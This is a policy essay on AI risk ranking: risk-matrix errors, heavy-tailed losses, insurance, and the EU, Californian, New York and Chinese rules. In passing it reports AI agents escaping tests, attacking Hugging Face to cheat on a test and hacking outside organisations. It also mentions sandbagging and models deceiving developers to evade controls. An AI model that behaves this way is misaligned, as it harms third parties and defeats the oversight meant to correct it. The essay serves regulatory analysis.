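The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns. Suppose likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 100 and divided at 50. A risk above 50 on both scales is high, a risk below 50 on both is low, and anything else is medium. A risk with a likelihood of 51% and a severity of 5 is medium, with an expected harm of 2.55. A risk with a likelihood of 49% and a severity of 49 is low, although its expected harm is 24, about nine times as large.

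More rows and columns would reduce these errors, but every cell would still cover a range of values. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

The errors are worst when severe harms are less likely than mild ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain an example from Cox in which likelihood falls steadily as severity rises. If every risk's likelihood and severity add up to 75 on the grid above, the low risks have expected harms between 12.5 and 14.1, while every medium risk has less than 12.5. Choosing risks at random would therefore work better than dealing with the medium ones first. AI risks may well follow a similar pattern, because developers put their strongest safeguards around the most dangerous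 abilities.

Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit to test whether a larger risk could receive a lower rating than a smaller one. The more severe infections were rarer, but no infection rated low had a larger calculated risk than one rated medium. This reversal appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections to fill a gap in the data. Still, the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest.

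The ranking in the same data also depends heavily on the severity scale. The researchers gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, which they placed in the mildest category, a severity of 10. TT virus was so common among donors that its calculated risk was 30 times that of HIV. HIV would have ranked above TT virus if they had given it a severity of 10 million, and no measurement can determine how many trivial infections are as bad as one case of HIV.

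Users also can't add ratings together, according to an international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote. If each of the 400 hospitals in the earlier example rates its one wrong dose every four years as low, there is no rule for combining the 400 low ratings into a high one. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, advises customers to spend less time debating whether a probability deserves a 3 or a 4, and more time mapping out possible accidents and checking the controls that should prevent them. For the hospitals, this would mean finding out whether anyone checks the doses, which is useful to know whatever the rating.

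### When the average depends on very rare losses

Using numbers avoids the matrix's errors, but only if someone can estimate the average loss. With a heavy tail, that takes far more data than most people would expect. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)ᵃ

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The median loss is m × 2^(1/a). The mean is m × a / (a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With a smallest loss of $1 million, the results are:

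| Exponent | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million |
| 1.2 | $1.8 million | $6 million |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million |
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million |
| 1 | $2 million | Infinite |

At an exponent of 1.1, half of the mean comes from losses above $1 billion, but only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. A record of 100 losses has a 95% chance of containing no loss that large. The average loss across such records is about $5.5 million, half the true mean.

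Estimating the exponent first doesn't solve the problem. If the true exponent is 1.1, an estimate from 100 losses has a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be 1.0 or 1.2. In the table, the mean loss is infinite at 1.0 and $6 million at 1.2. Nobody knows whether losses from AI even follow a Pareto distribution, or what the exponent would be if they do.

A heavy tail also makes a company's own ranking a poor guide for a regulator. If the company would go bankrupt after losing $1 billion, it would bear about $6 million of the $11 million average loss, and other people would bear the rest. A ranking based only on losses to its shareholders would therefore leave out nearly half of the expected harm.

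### The dismal theorem

In the Pareto example, the tail is heavy because of how losses happen. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that ignorance can also make a tail heavy.

Suppose yearly losses follow a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but the analyst has only five years of data. If the analyst treats the average and standard deviation of those five years as exact, the estimated chance that next year's loss will be more than five standard deviations above the average is 1 in 3.5 million. But losses can easily vary less over five years than they would over a longer period. Allowing for this in the usual way raises the estimate to about 1 in 200. More years of data would reduce the gap, but with any finite record, the far tail of the analyst's forecast would stay heavier than a bell curve's.

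Weitzman combined this with the common economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the formulas economists often use, that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. When an analyst adds up the possible disasters, the probabilities of the worst ones shrink too slowly to offset the rising value of a dollar, so the expected loss is infinite. This result is called the dismal theorem, and an analyst who took it literally in a cost-benefit analysis would recommend giving up almost anything for a slightly smaller chance of ruin.

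Weitzman doesn't recommend that. He makes the total finite by putting a limited value on avoiding the end of civilization, much as regulators put a value on preventing one death. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which he calls "presumably very big" and which nobody can look up.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. One is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit. If it did, he points out, people would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, which real societies don't do. The other is that the tail is heavy enough for the probabilities to fall more slowly than the values rise. For climate change, Nordhaus used evidence from ancient climates to set an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. He also found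 that the tail of past economic disasters was not heavy enough. He concluded that no "loaded gun" had been found, but that people should keep looking for one.

The dispute continues. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem with three climate models. Two did not support it, and one did at low discount rates, which give harm in the distant future almost as much weight as harm today. They also analyzed earlier estimates and could not rule out the theorem.

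Nordhaus also offers a practical test of whether a tail matters. Suppose officials writing a building code consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, and calculate that houses should be 100 meters from a fault. They then lower the cutoff to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and recalculate each time. If the distance stays near 100 meters, they can ignore the tail. If it keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy.

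An AI developer could do the same with the barrier around a model under test. If planning for rarer and rarer escapes keeps leading to the same barrier, nobody has to estimate the rarest one. If each rarer escape requires a stronger barrier, the developer needs some other reason to stop, and AI has no equivalent of ancient climates to limit how bad the worst case could be.

The worst outcomes may also be beyond anyone's control. Nordhaus notes that if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, even if they account for most of the expected loss. This is another reason to rank risks by how much harm a measure would prevent.

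### Harms that nobody can forecast

These calculations all start from some probability, even a poorly known one. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that generative AI risks often have no known probability at all. Her report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, distinguishes older software, which follows fixed rules, from generative models, which produce endlessly varied output and interact with human systems that people don't fully understand either. In her view, no risk-management process can prevent a harm that nobody could have known about in advance. She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and she prefers rules for particular uses, ways to compensate victims, and insurance.

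Another article from AEI recalls the rule that a man with a red flag had to walk ahead of early motor cars. As long as he warned people, they did not need to learn how to behave around faster traffic. The article suggests that AI regulators may be making the same mistake by borrowing tools that worked for older technologies.

Howell's argument is persuasive for harms that people can survive and put right. A customer who loses $500 because of a chatbot's bad advice can get the money back, and developers can improve the next version. The argument is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, because nobody could compensate the dead and a society can't learn by trial and error if the disaster destroys it.

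She also seems to underrate precautions that don't depend on a forecast. OpenAI did not foresee that its models would attack Hugging Face to cheat on a test, but a test network with no route to the internet would have blocked the attack whatever its purpose. Pooled error reports could reveal the hospitals' wrong dose without anyone first guessing which drug was involved.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a narrower case. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI can't provide one. They consider three ways to support such an estimate:

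- **Past cases:** insurers can count earlier car accidents, but nothing that has happened so far resembles extinction by AI.
- **Theory:** astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory describes how AI and its governance will develop.
- **Judgment:** experts can simply give a number, but the numbers vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave figures from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%.

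A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates of small risks are accurate, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating those risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

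That number is so large mainly because forecasters who answer questions about different events have different luck. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and if all the questions concerned events less than 1% likely, about 1,000 would be enough. A large forecasting contest could ask that many. A stronger objection is that skill at ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to predicting the end of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced an alien landing, and the end of humanity is at least as far from ordinary questions as that.

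Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, so it is weaker for smaller disasters. An AI-assisted attack that shuts down 50 hospitals would resemble many earlier cyberattacks, so an analyst could at least start an estimate from those. They also think forecasts of AI's economic effects and of progress on specific tasks can be useful for policy.

### Leaving a risk out is also a choice

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI models. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Newsom and several members of Congress objected that nobody had observed the harms the bill targeted. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) acknowledges that there are no statistics on catastrophes that have never happened, but argues that people can sometimes foresee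 an unprecedented disaster.

A regulator who leaves an unquantified risk out of a ranking in effect gives it a weight of zero. For example, a failure of System B from the first section costs $10 billion, and the analyst could not tell whether the yearly chance was 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Suppose a safeguard would remove the fault for $5 million a year. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of failure is above 1 in 2,000. A regulator who rejects it because nobody can defend a probability is still acting on an indefensible assumption that the chance is lower than that.

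If the safeguard cost only $500,000 a year, it would be worth buying at all three probabilities, so the decision wouldn't depend on which one is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. LawAI, a research group on AI law, takes a similar view, which it calls "radical optionality". It wants governments to pursue measures that add safety without slowing innovation much.

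The agreement does not extend to expensive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that someone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

The sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others. Weitzman, writing about climate change, put it on analysts who ignore the tail. Better data might make the question less pressing, but the answer depends on how someone weighs liberty against safety.

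### More than one number

Some of the confusion comes from asking experts for a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two quantities instead. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

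Lohn uses the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three unknown sides. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 because only one side definitely has a star, while plausibility is 4/6 because up to four sides could have one. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star, but a reader couldn't tell from that number that three sides are unknown.

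Two experts could likewise both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% but have very different amounts of evidence. One might have good evidence both for and against it, in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The other might have almost no evidence, with the little there is three to one against catastrophe. In Lohn's figures for such a case, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A regulator could reasonably start reducing the risk in the first case and fund research in the second.

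This improvement requires only a couple of extra questions. But a regulator can't use it to decide what to do while waiting for research on a danger that is nearly 100% plausible and has almost no evidence behind it.

### Matching the strategy to the kind of ignorance

Klinke and Renn answer that by describing a scheme from Germany's advisory council on global change. The scheme sorts serious risks into six classes with names from Greek mythology, each with a management strategy. Science-based strategies rely on experts to measure and reduce the risk. Precautionary strategies limit the possible damage before anyone has proved that it will occur. Discursive strategies use public discussion to build awareness and trust. The last column below applies the classes to AI, which Klinke and Renn did not discuss.

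| Class | What people know | Original example | Strategy | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Very unlikely, very severe | Dams, nuclear power | Science-based | System B, if its odds are known |
| Cyclops | Severity fairly well known, likelihood uncertain | Earthquakes, new infectious diseases | Science-based, with some precaution | An AI-assisted attack on hospitals |
| Pythia | Likelihood and severity both uncertain | Sudden climate shifts | Precautionary | Models that pursue their own goals |
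| Pandora | Widespread, lasting damage that is hard to trace to a cause | Some human interventions in the environment | Precautionary | A gradual narrowing of ideas |
| Cassandra | Likely and severe, but delayed | Loss of biodiversity | Discursive | Loss of medical skill, if it proves severe |
| Medusa | The public is much more afraid than experts | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive | No clear case |

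The scheme improves on a single ranking because it helps a regulator act when estimates of likelihood or severity are missing. For example, a regulator can fund work on a Pythia risk before anyone has estimated its probability. The scheme also considers whether people could reverse the damage and how long it would take to appear, which expected harm leaves out.

The council's classification fits AI imperfectly. The Medusa class is for risks that experts broadly agree are small, but AI experts disagree with one another. No class covers dangers that people know will recur but whose worst outcome is unclear, and models that break out of tests arguably now fit that description. The council also deliberately excluded small accidents that claim many victims because a technology is widespread, such as car crashes. That rules out the hospitals' wrong dose and most fraud, so a regulator would need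 another method for much of the harm that AI already does.

Assigning a danger to a class helps in choosing a strategy for managing it, but not in setting priorities within that class. If three dangers all belong to the Pythia class and there is only enough money to address one, the classification gives no reason to choose one over the others.

### Preparing for surprises

Kolt proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness" for regulators, drawing on public health, financial regulation and climate policy. The first, anticipation, makes preventing large-scale harm an explicit goal of regulation. Under the next three, regulators should diversify, choose measures that can work at a large scale, and keep experimenting with new ones. The last is to recalibrate cost-benefit analysis so that the worst outcomes count for more.

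Diversification may be the most useful of these because it doesn't require a forecast. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous events. If they fail independently, only 1% of those events will get past both. If both rely on the same AI model to recognize danger, they may miss the same events, and the second safeguard then adds almost nothing. Kolt therefore asks for measures that are uncorrelated as well as diverse. There is evidence that different companies' models often make the same mistakes, so buying the second safeguard from another supplier may not be enough to make the failures independent.

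Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes is harder to put into practice. Systems A and B both have an expected harm of $10 million a year, so any extra weight for catastrophes puts B first. But if the chance of B's failure could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, doubling its weight matters much less than getting the estimate right. A very large weight would recreate the problem with the dismal theorem, because the most extreme scenario anyone could describe would always rank first.

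### Pricing disasters that have not happened

American insurers had to price a fictional car bombing in Atlanta as part of a yearly exercise called a data call. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government run a similar exercise for AI.

The exercise belongs to a program that Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under it, insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. In the Treasury's scenario for 2026, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The scenario gives the exact coordinates of the crash and assumes the cloud service is back within a week.

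All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. The program costs $4 million to $7 million a year. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a yearly exercise for AI would build expertise before a disaster and would suggest precautions governments could take now. They also expect underwriters, who price risks for a living, to calm exaggerated fears.

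The proposal is easy to support at that price, but it would give a regulator only one of the two estimates a ranking needs. Insurers estimate how much a scenario would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. A precise loss estimate of $240 billion might also make an absurd scenario look more credible. The proposal would still make the break-even calculation for system B possible, because that calculation needs only the size of the loss and the cost of the safeguard.

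Carpenter and colleagues raise the problem of scale. An AI disaster could be global, and one failure could set off others, while the terrorism scenarios are specific and local. They reply that insurers already have to think about many of the pieces, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic, and that in late 2001 people considered terrorism uninsurable too. That is a fair reason to try, but it would be less reassuring if most insurers used the same commercial software to produce their estimates, because 700 answers from one tool would be little more useful than one. Moody's is developing a tool for part of this work.

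The exercise would also miss harm that no insurance policy covers. Insurers can price a hospital's closure, but they have no claims data on a society where people gradually stop thinking for themselves.

### Which losses insurers can pool

Howell's preference for insurance depends on whether losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of an AI fault. Expected claims are $100 million a year, or $100,000 per company. If the faults are independent, there will be about ten claims a year and very rarely more than 20, so the insurer needs a reserve of about $100 million beyond expected claims. If investors want an 8% return on that reserve, the premium is about $108,000 per company, before other costs.

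Now suppose all 1,000 companies use one model and can fail only together. The expected claims are still $100 million a year, but they now come from a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss. The insurer would need $9.9 billion in reserve, and at 8% the premium would rise to about $890,000 per company. Few customers would pay nearly nine times their expected loss. A ranking by expected harm would treat the two cases as equal, although an insurer would readily cover the first and probably refuse to cover the second.

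Insurers can pass some correlated losses on to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. For the rest, a government usually has to step in, as it did for terrorism. Taxpayers would then bear the tail risk, and the government would have to decide how much of it to accept. Howell hoped insurance could replace that judgment.

Losses that happen independently can still reach an insurer all at once. Although the hospitals' dosing fault looks easy to insure because it harms patients at a steady rate, it could go unnoticed for ten years. The supplier could then face claims for 1,000 wrong doses in the month someone finds it.

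## How do regulators use these categories now?

Lawmakers have to decide what developers must do even about risks that insurers can decline because they can't price them. The EU names particular risks and sets criteria for adding others. California and New York measure harm by the number of deaths and injuries and the dollar value of damage. Guidance in China grades AI by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. These choices determine which companies have duties and which harms no company has to look for.

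### The European definition and its four named risks

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The hospitals' dosing assistant is a system, but the model it runs on, which might also write advertisements and computer code, falls under separate rules. Duties about systemic risk (EU) apply only to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

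Developers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks (EU), but the Act's definition doesn't name any. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, named four in the chapter on safety and security:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons.
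- **Loss of control:** people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

A company that signs the Code must treat all four as risks of its model. It must also look for other risks, starting from five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples under these headings include major accidents, privacy, mental health, economic security, concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans.

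Any of these other risks counts as systemic (EU) only if it meets all three parts of the Act's definition: specific to the most advanced models, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. Samwald and colleagues call these characteristics "essential" and add six "contributing" ones. A risk is more of a concern if it:

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with the model's reach
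- can strike faster than people can respond
- can set off other risks or a chain reaction
- is difficult or impossible to reverse
- lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm

Several of these characteristics fill gaps in the older frameworks. Speed was missing from most of them, chain reactions are central to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, and Klinke and Renn's classes take account of irreversibility. But the Code doesn't weight the characteristics or set a minimum score. A slow, reversible risk can qualify, while a risk with all six contributing characteristics doesn't if it lacks one of the essential three. When in doubt, companies should interpret the list in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm. Companies therefore have a lot of freedom to decide what counts beyond the four named risks.

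When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks. This differs slightly from the Code, under which fundamental rights are one of the areas a company must consider, and the company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk (EU) there.

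### How the list changed between drafts

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, named six risks: versions of the present four, the use of AI to automate AI research, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were left. The final text still lists automated research as one possible source of loss of control. Discrimination moved to a second list, which the third draft made optional for companies to consider.

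The Act's definition probably explains much of this. A simple program that ranks job applicants can discriminate on a large scale, so it is hard to argue that discrimination is specific to the most advanced models. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected to making the second list optional. The final text partly meets their objection, because companies now have to go through the identification process, which lists non-discrimination as an example, but they don't have to end up testing for discrimination.

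Hugging Face complained during the drafting that speculative risks were crowding out documented ones. The incident records supported this complaint, since Li and colleagues found far more impersonation than cyberattacks, and impersonation has no category of its own among the four. Loss of control and cyber offence no longer look speculative after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face itself, but the complaint is still fair for harms such as deepfake impersonation, which hurt people every day and don't require a frontier model.

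Meta wanted less regulation, not a different list of risks. It refused to sign the Code, saying the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

The list was meant to be temporary but is still in use. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as help for companies while other bodies write technical standards. According to the European Parliament's summary, the European Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Only such standards would create a legal presumption that companies following them comply. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, which gives companies weaker protection.

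### From a named risk to a duty

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at hacking. Cyber offence is on the list, so the company can't dismiss it as irrelevant. It has to write scenarios, such as a criminal using the model to shut down a hospital network. It then gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen and estimates the risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must finish this process before putting the model on the market.

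Samwald and colleagues set fairly demanding conditions for the tests. Testers should be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the criminals in the scenarios, and they should minimize the chance that the model is sandbagging. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most risks. Companies also need independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is no more dangerous than an earlier one whose risks were acceptable.

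The Code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance. Companies must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Structural categories often leave nobody in charge, and assigning these roles is one way to address that problem.

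The weak point is that companies decide what is acceptable by defining their own risk tiers, which are levels of danger that call for particular safeguards. One company might set its highest cyber tier at a model that can break into a small firm's network without help, while another might set it at a model that can shut down a national power grid. A model between these two levels would need the strongest safeguards at the first company but not at the second, even though both companies tested for cyber offence and reported the result.

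GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies assess biological risk with different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so regulators have trouble comparing the results. Companies also pay less consistent attention to special arrangements such as trusted access programs, which give selected users a version of a model that isn't available to the public. If that version has weaker safeguards, it may be riskier in some ways than the public one, and testing the public version won't reveal those risks.

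*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind safety claims. A company would have to disclose, for example, what it means by "safe" and when it decides to stop testing, but regulators would not dictate the answers. This would make differences between the two cyber tiers visible, but it would not stop a company from choosing the more convenient one.

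### Forecasting the next tier

The companies that signed the Code meet in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The taskforce's third meeting covered two of the harder duties, forecasting risks and addressing harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

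For each risk with tiers, the Code requires a company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes this forecasting as a central proposal at the meeting.

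Planning around a range of dates is safer than planning around a single date. A company that had relied on one date from Epoch AI's trend would have been unprepared for Claude Mythos Preview, which came months before that date. A range that began well before it would at least have given the company a reason to start preparing early.

These forecasts can soon be checked against what happens, unlike the Delphi panel's estimates of catastrophe. If a company repeatedly gives a 20% chance of crossing a tier within a year and crosses it most of the time, the AI Office will know to trust its next forecast less. The Code also lets companies draw on forecasts they make jointly. But as long as each company defines its own tiers, an average of five forecasts could combine predicted dates for five different events.

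### Writing a scenario for manipulation

Harmful manipulation may be the hardest of the four risks to test for, because persuasion is legal and common. Samwald and colleagues single out conversations with many turns and cases where people don't know they are being influenced. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues had both features, but it moved opinions far less than one openly persuasive conversation did. A company that tested only for hidden persuasion would miss what seems to be the stronger method.

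That doesn't make the wording wrong, because people can object to an argument they recognize. But a good set of scenarios would include open persuasion too.

The word "strategic" also narrows the category. A chatbot that flatters users because flattery earned good ratings during training is not obviously following anyone's strategy, and it isn't targeting a population. Sycophancy might still qualify as a risk to mental health or to society as a whole, if the company decides that it is specific to the most advanced models. That would be difficult to show, since Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested.

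### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

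The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models in the EU's "systemic risk" category got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

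In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November, the Commission had followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

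As of December 6, the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could begin before the end of the month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The reported inquiries mostly concern cyber offence and loss of control, where there have been incidents. In a July interview with Soares (2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, suggested cyber risks as a starting point but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control merely because nobody had seen a "warning shot". Soares's article, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. The Commission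 has proposed hiring another 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

With so few staff, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies disclose. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, calls for the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act requires.

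### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The European category may not apply to the July break-in at all. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this means the Act doesn't cover the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

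The Commission takes a wider view, and told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risk (EU) lasts from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. The Code has similar wording, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. This supports the Commission's view, but a voluntary code can't give the Commission legal powers that the Act doesn't contain.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI used two models, and only one appears to have been unreleased. The exemption might protect the company's work on that prototype but not its use of GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were involved in the same attack. A rule with that result would be hard to defend, since Hugging Face's losses didn't depend on which model had been released.

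Even clear powers might come too late. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can respond to a recall by shutting down the model and switching to another. He suggests that regulators spell out the precautions they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. Such precautions would address how the harm happened and would also work for the next model.

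### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

California chose a threshold. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed a narrower law called SB 53 in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of the following:

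- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

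New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including its lower threshold for deaths and injuries. It allows 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The laws set a numerical minimum for severity but not for likelihood, which they cover only with the words "foreseeable and material". System B, with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion loss, is far above the dollar threshold, but competent lawyers could easily disagree about whether that probability is high enough to be material.

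The word "catastrophic" also means something quite different in these laws than it did to the Delphi panel. The panel's thresholds were 20,000 times as high for deaths and 100 times as high for financial losses. On its scale, 51 deaths would be "substantial" and a $1.1 billion loss would be "severe", both below "catastrophic". The panel's estimated chance of "catastrophe" is therefore not comparable to the chance of the kind of event these laws address.

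The single-incident rule excludes losses that accumulate over separate incidents. Ten scam campaigns that each take $200 million from 100,000 people would cost $2 billion, but a court would probably not treat a million separate thefts as one incident. The clause on theft would also not cover human scammers who use a model as a tool, because a person supervises the work. If a model ran a fraud by itself and stole more than $1 billion in one operation, the law could apply.

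The definition also excludes most ordinary malfunctions. Suppose a faulty model gave 60 patients fatal overdoses on the same day. That might well count as a single incident with more than 50 deaths, but the model would not have helped with a weapon, escaped anyone's control or done anything resembling an intentional crime.

California's law has an advantage over the EU's because it covers the development and internal use of a model, which leaves less doubt about whether it applies to a test. But an escape during a test may still not be reportable. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, and there are no reports that the attack on Hugging Face injured anyone. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, with an exception for evaluations designed to produce that behavior.

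### Grading in China

In September 2025, Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, not law. It separates risks from the technology itself, risks from how people apply it, and wider consequences for society. It grades risks by the setting in which people use the AI, the AI's level of intelligence and the scale of use.

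This approach would classify the dosing assistant better than a list of frontier dangers would. The assistant works in a sensitive setting and serves 400 hospitals, so it could get a high risk grade even if its abilities were modest. The same model would get a lower grade if one company used it to write advertisements. The method includes scale, which most of the older frameworks left out.

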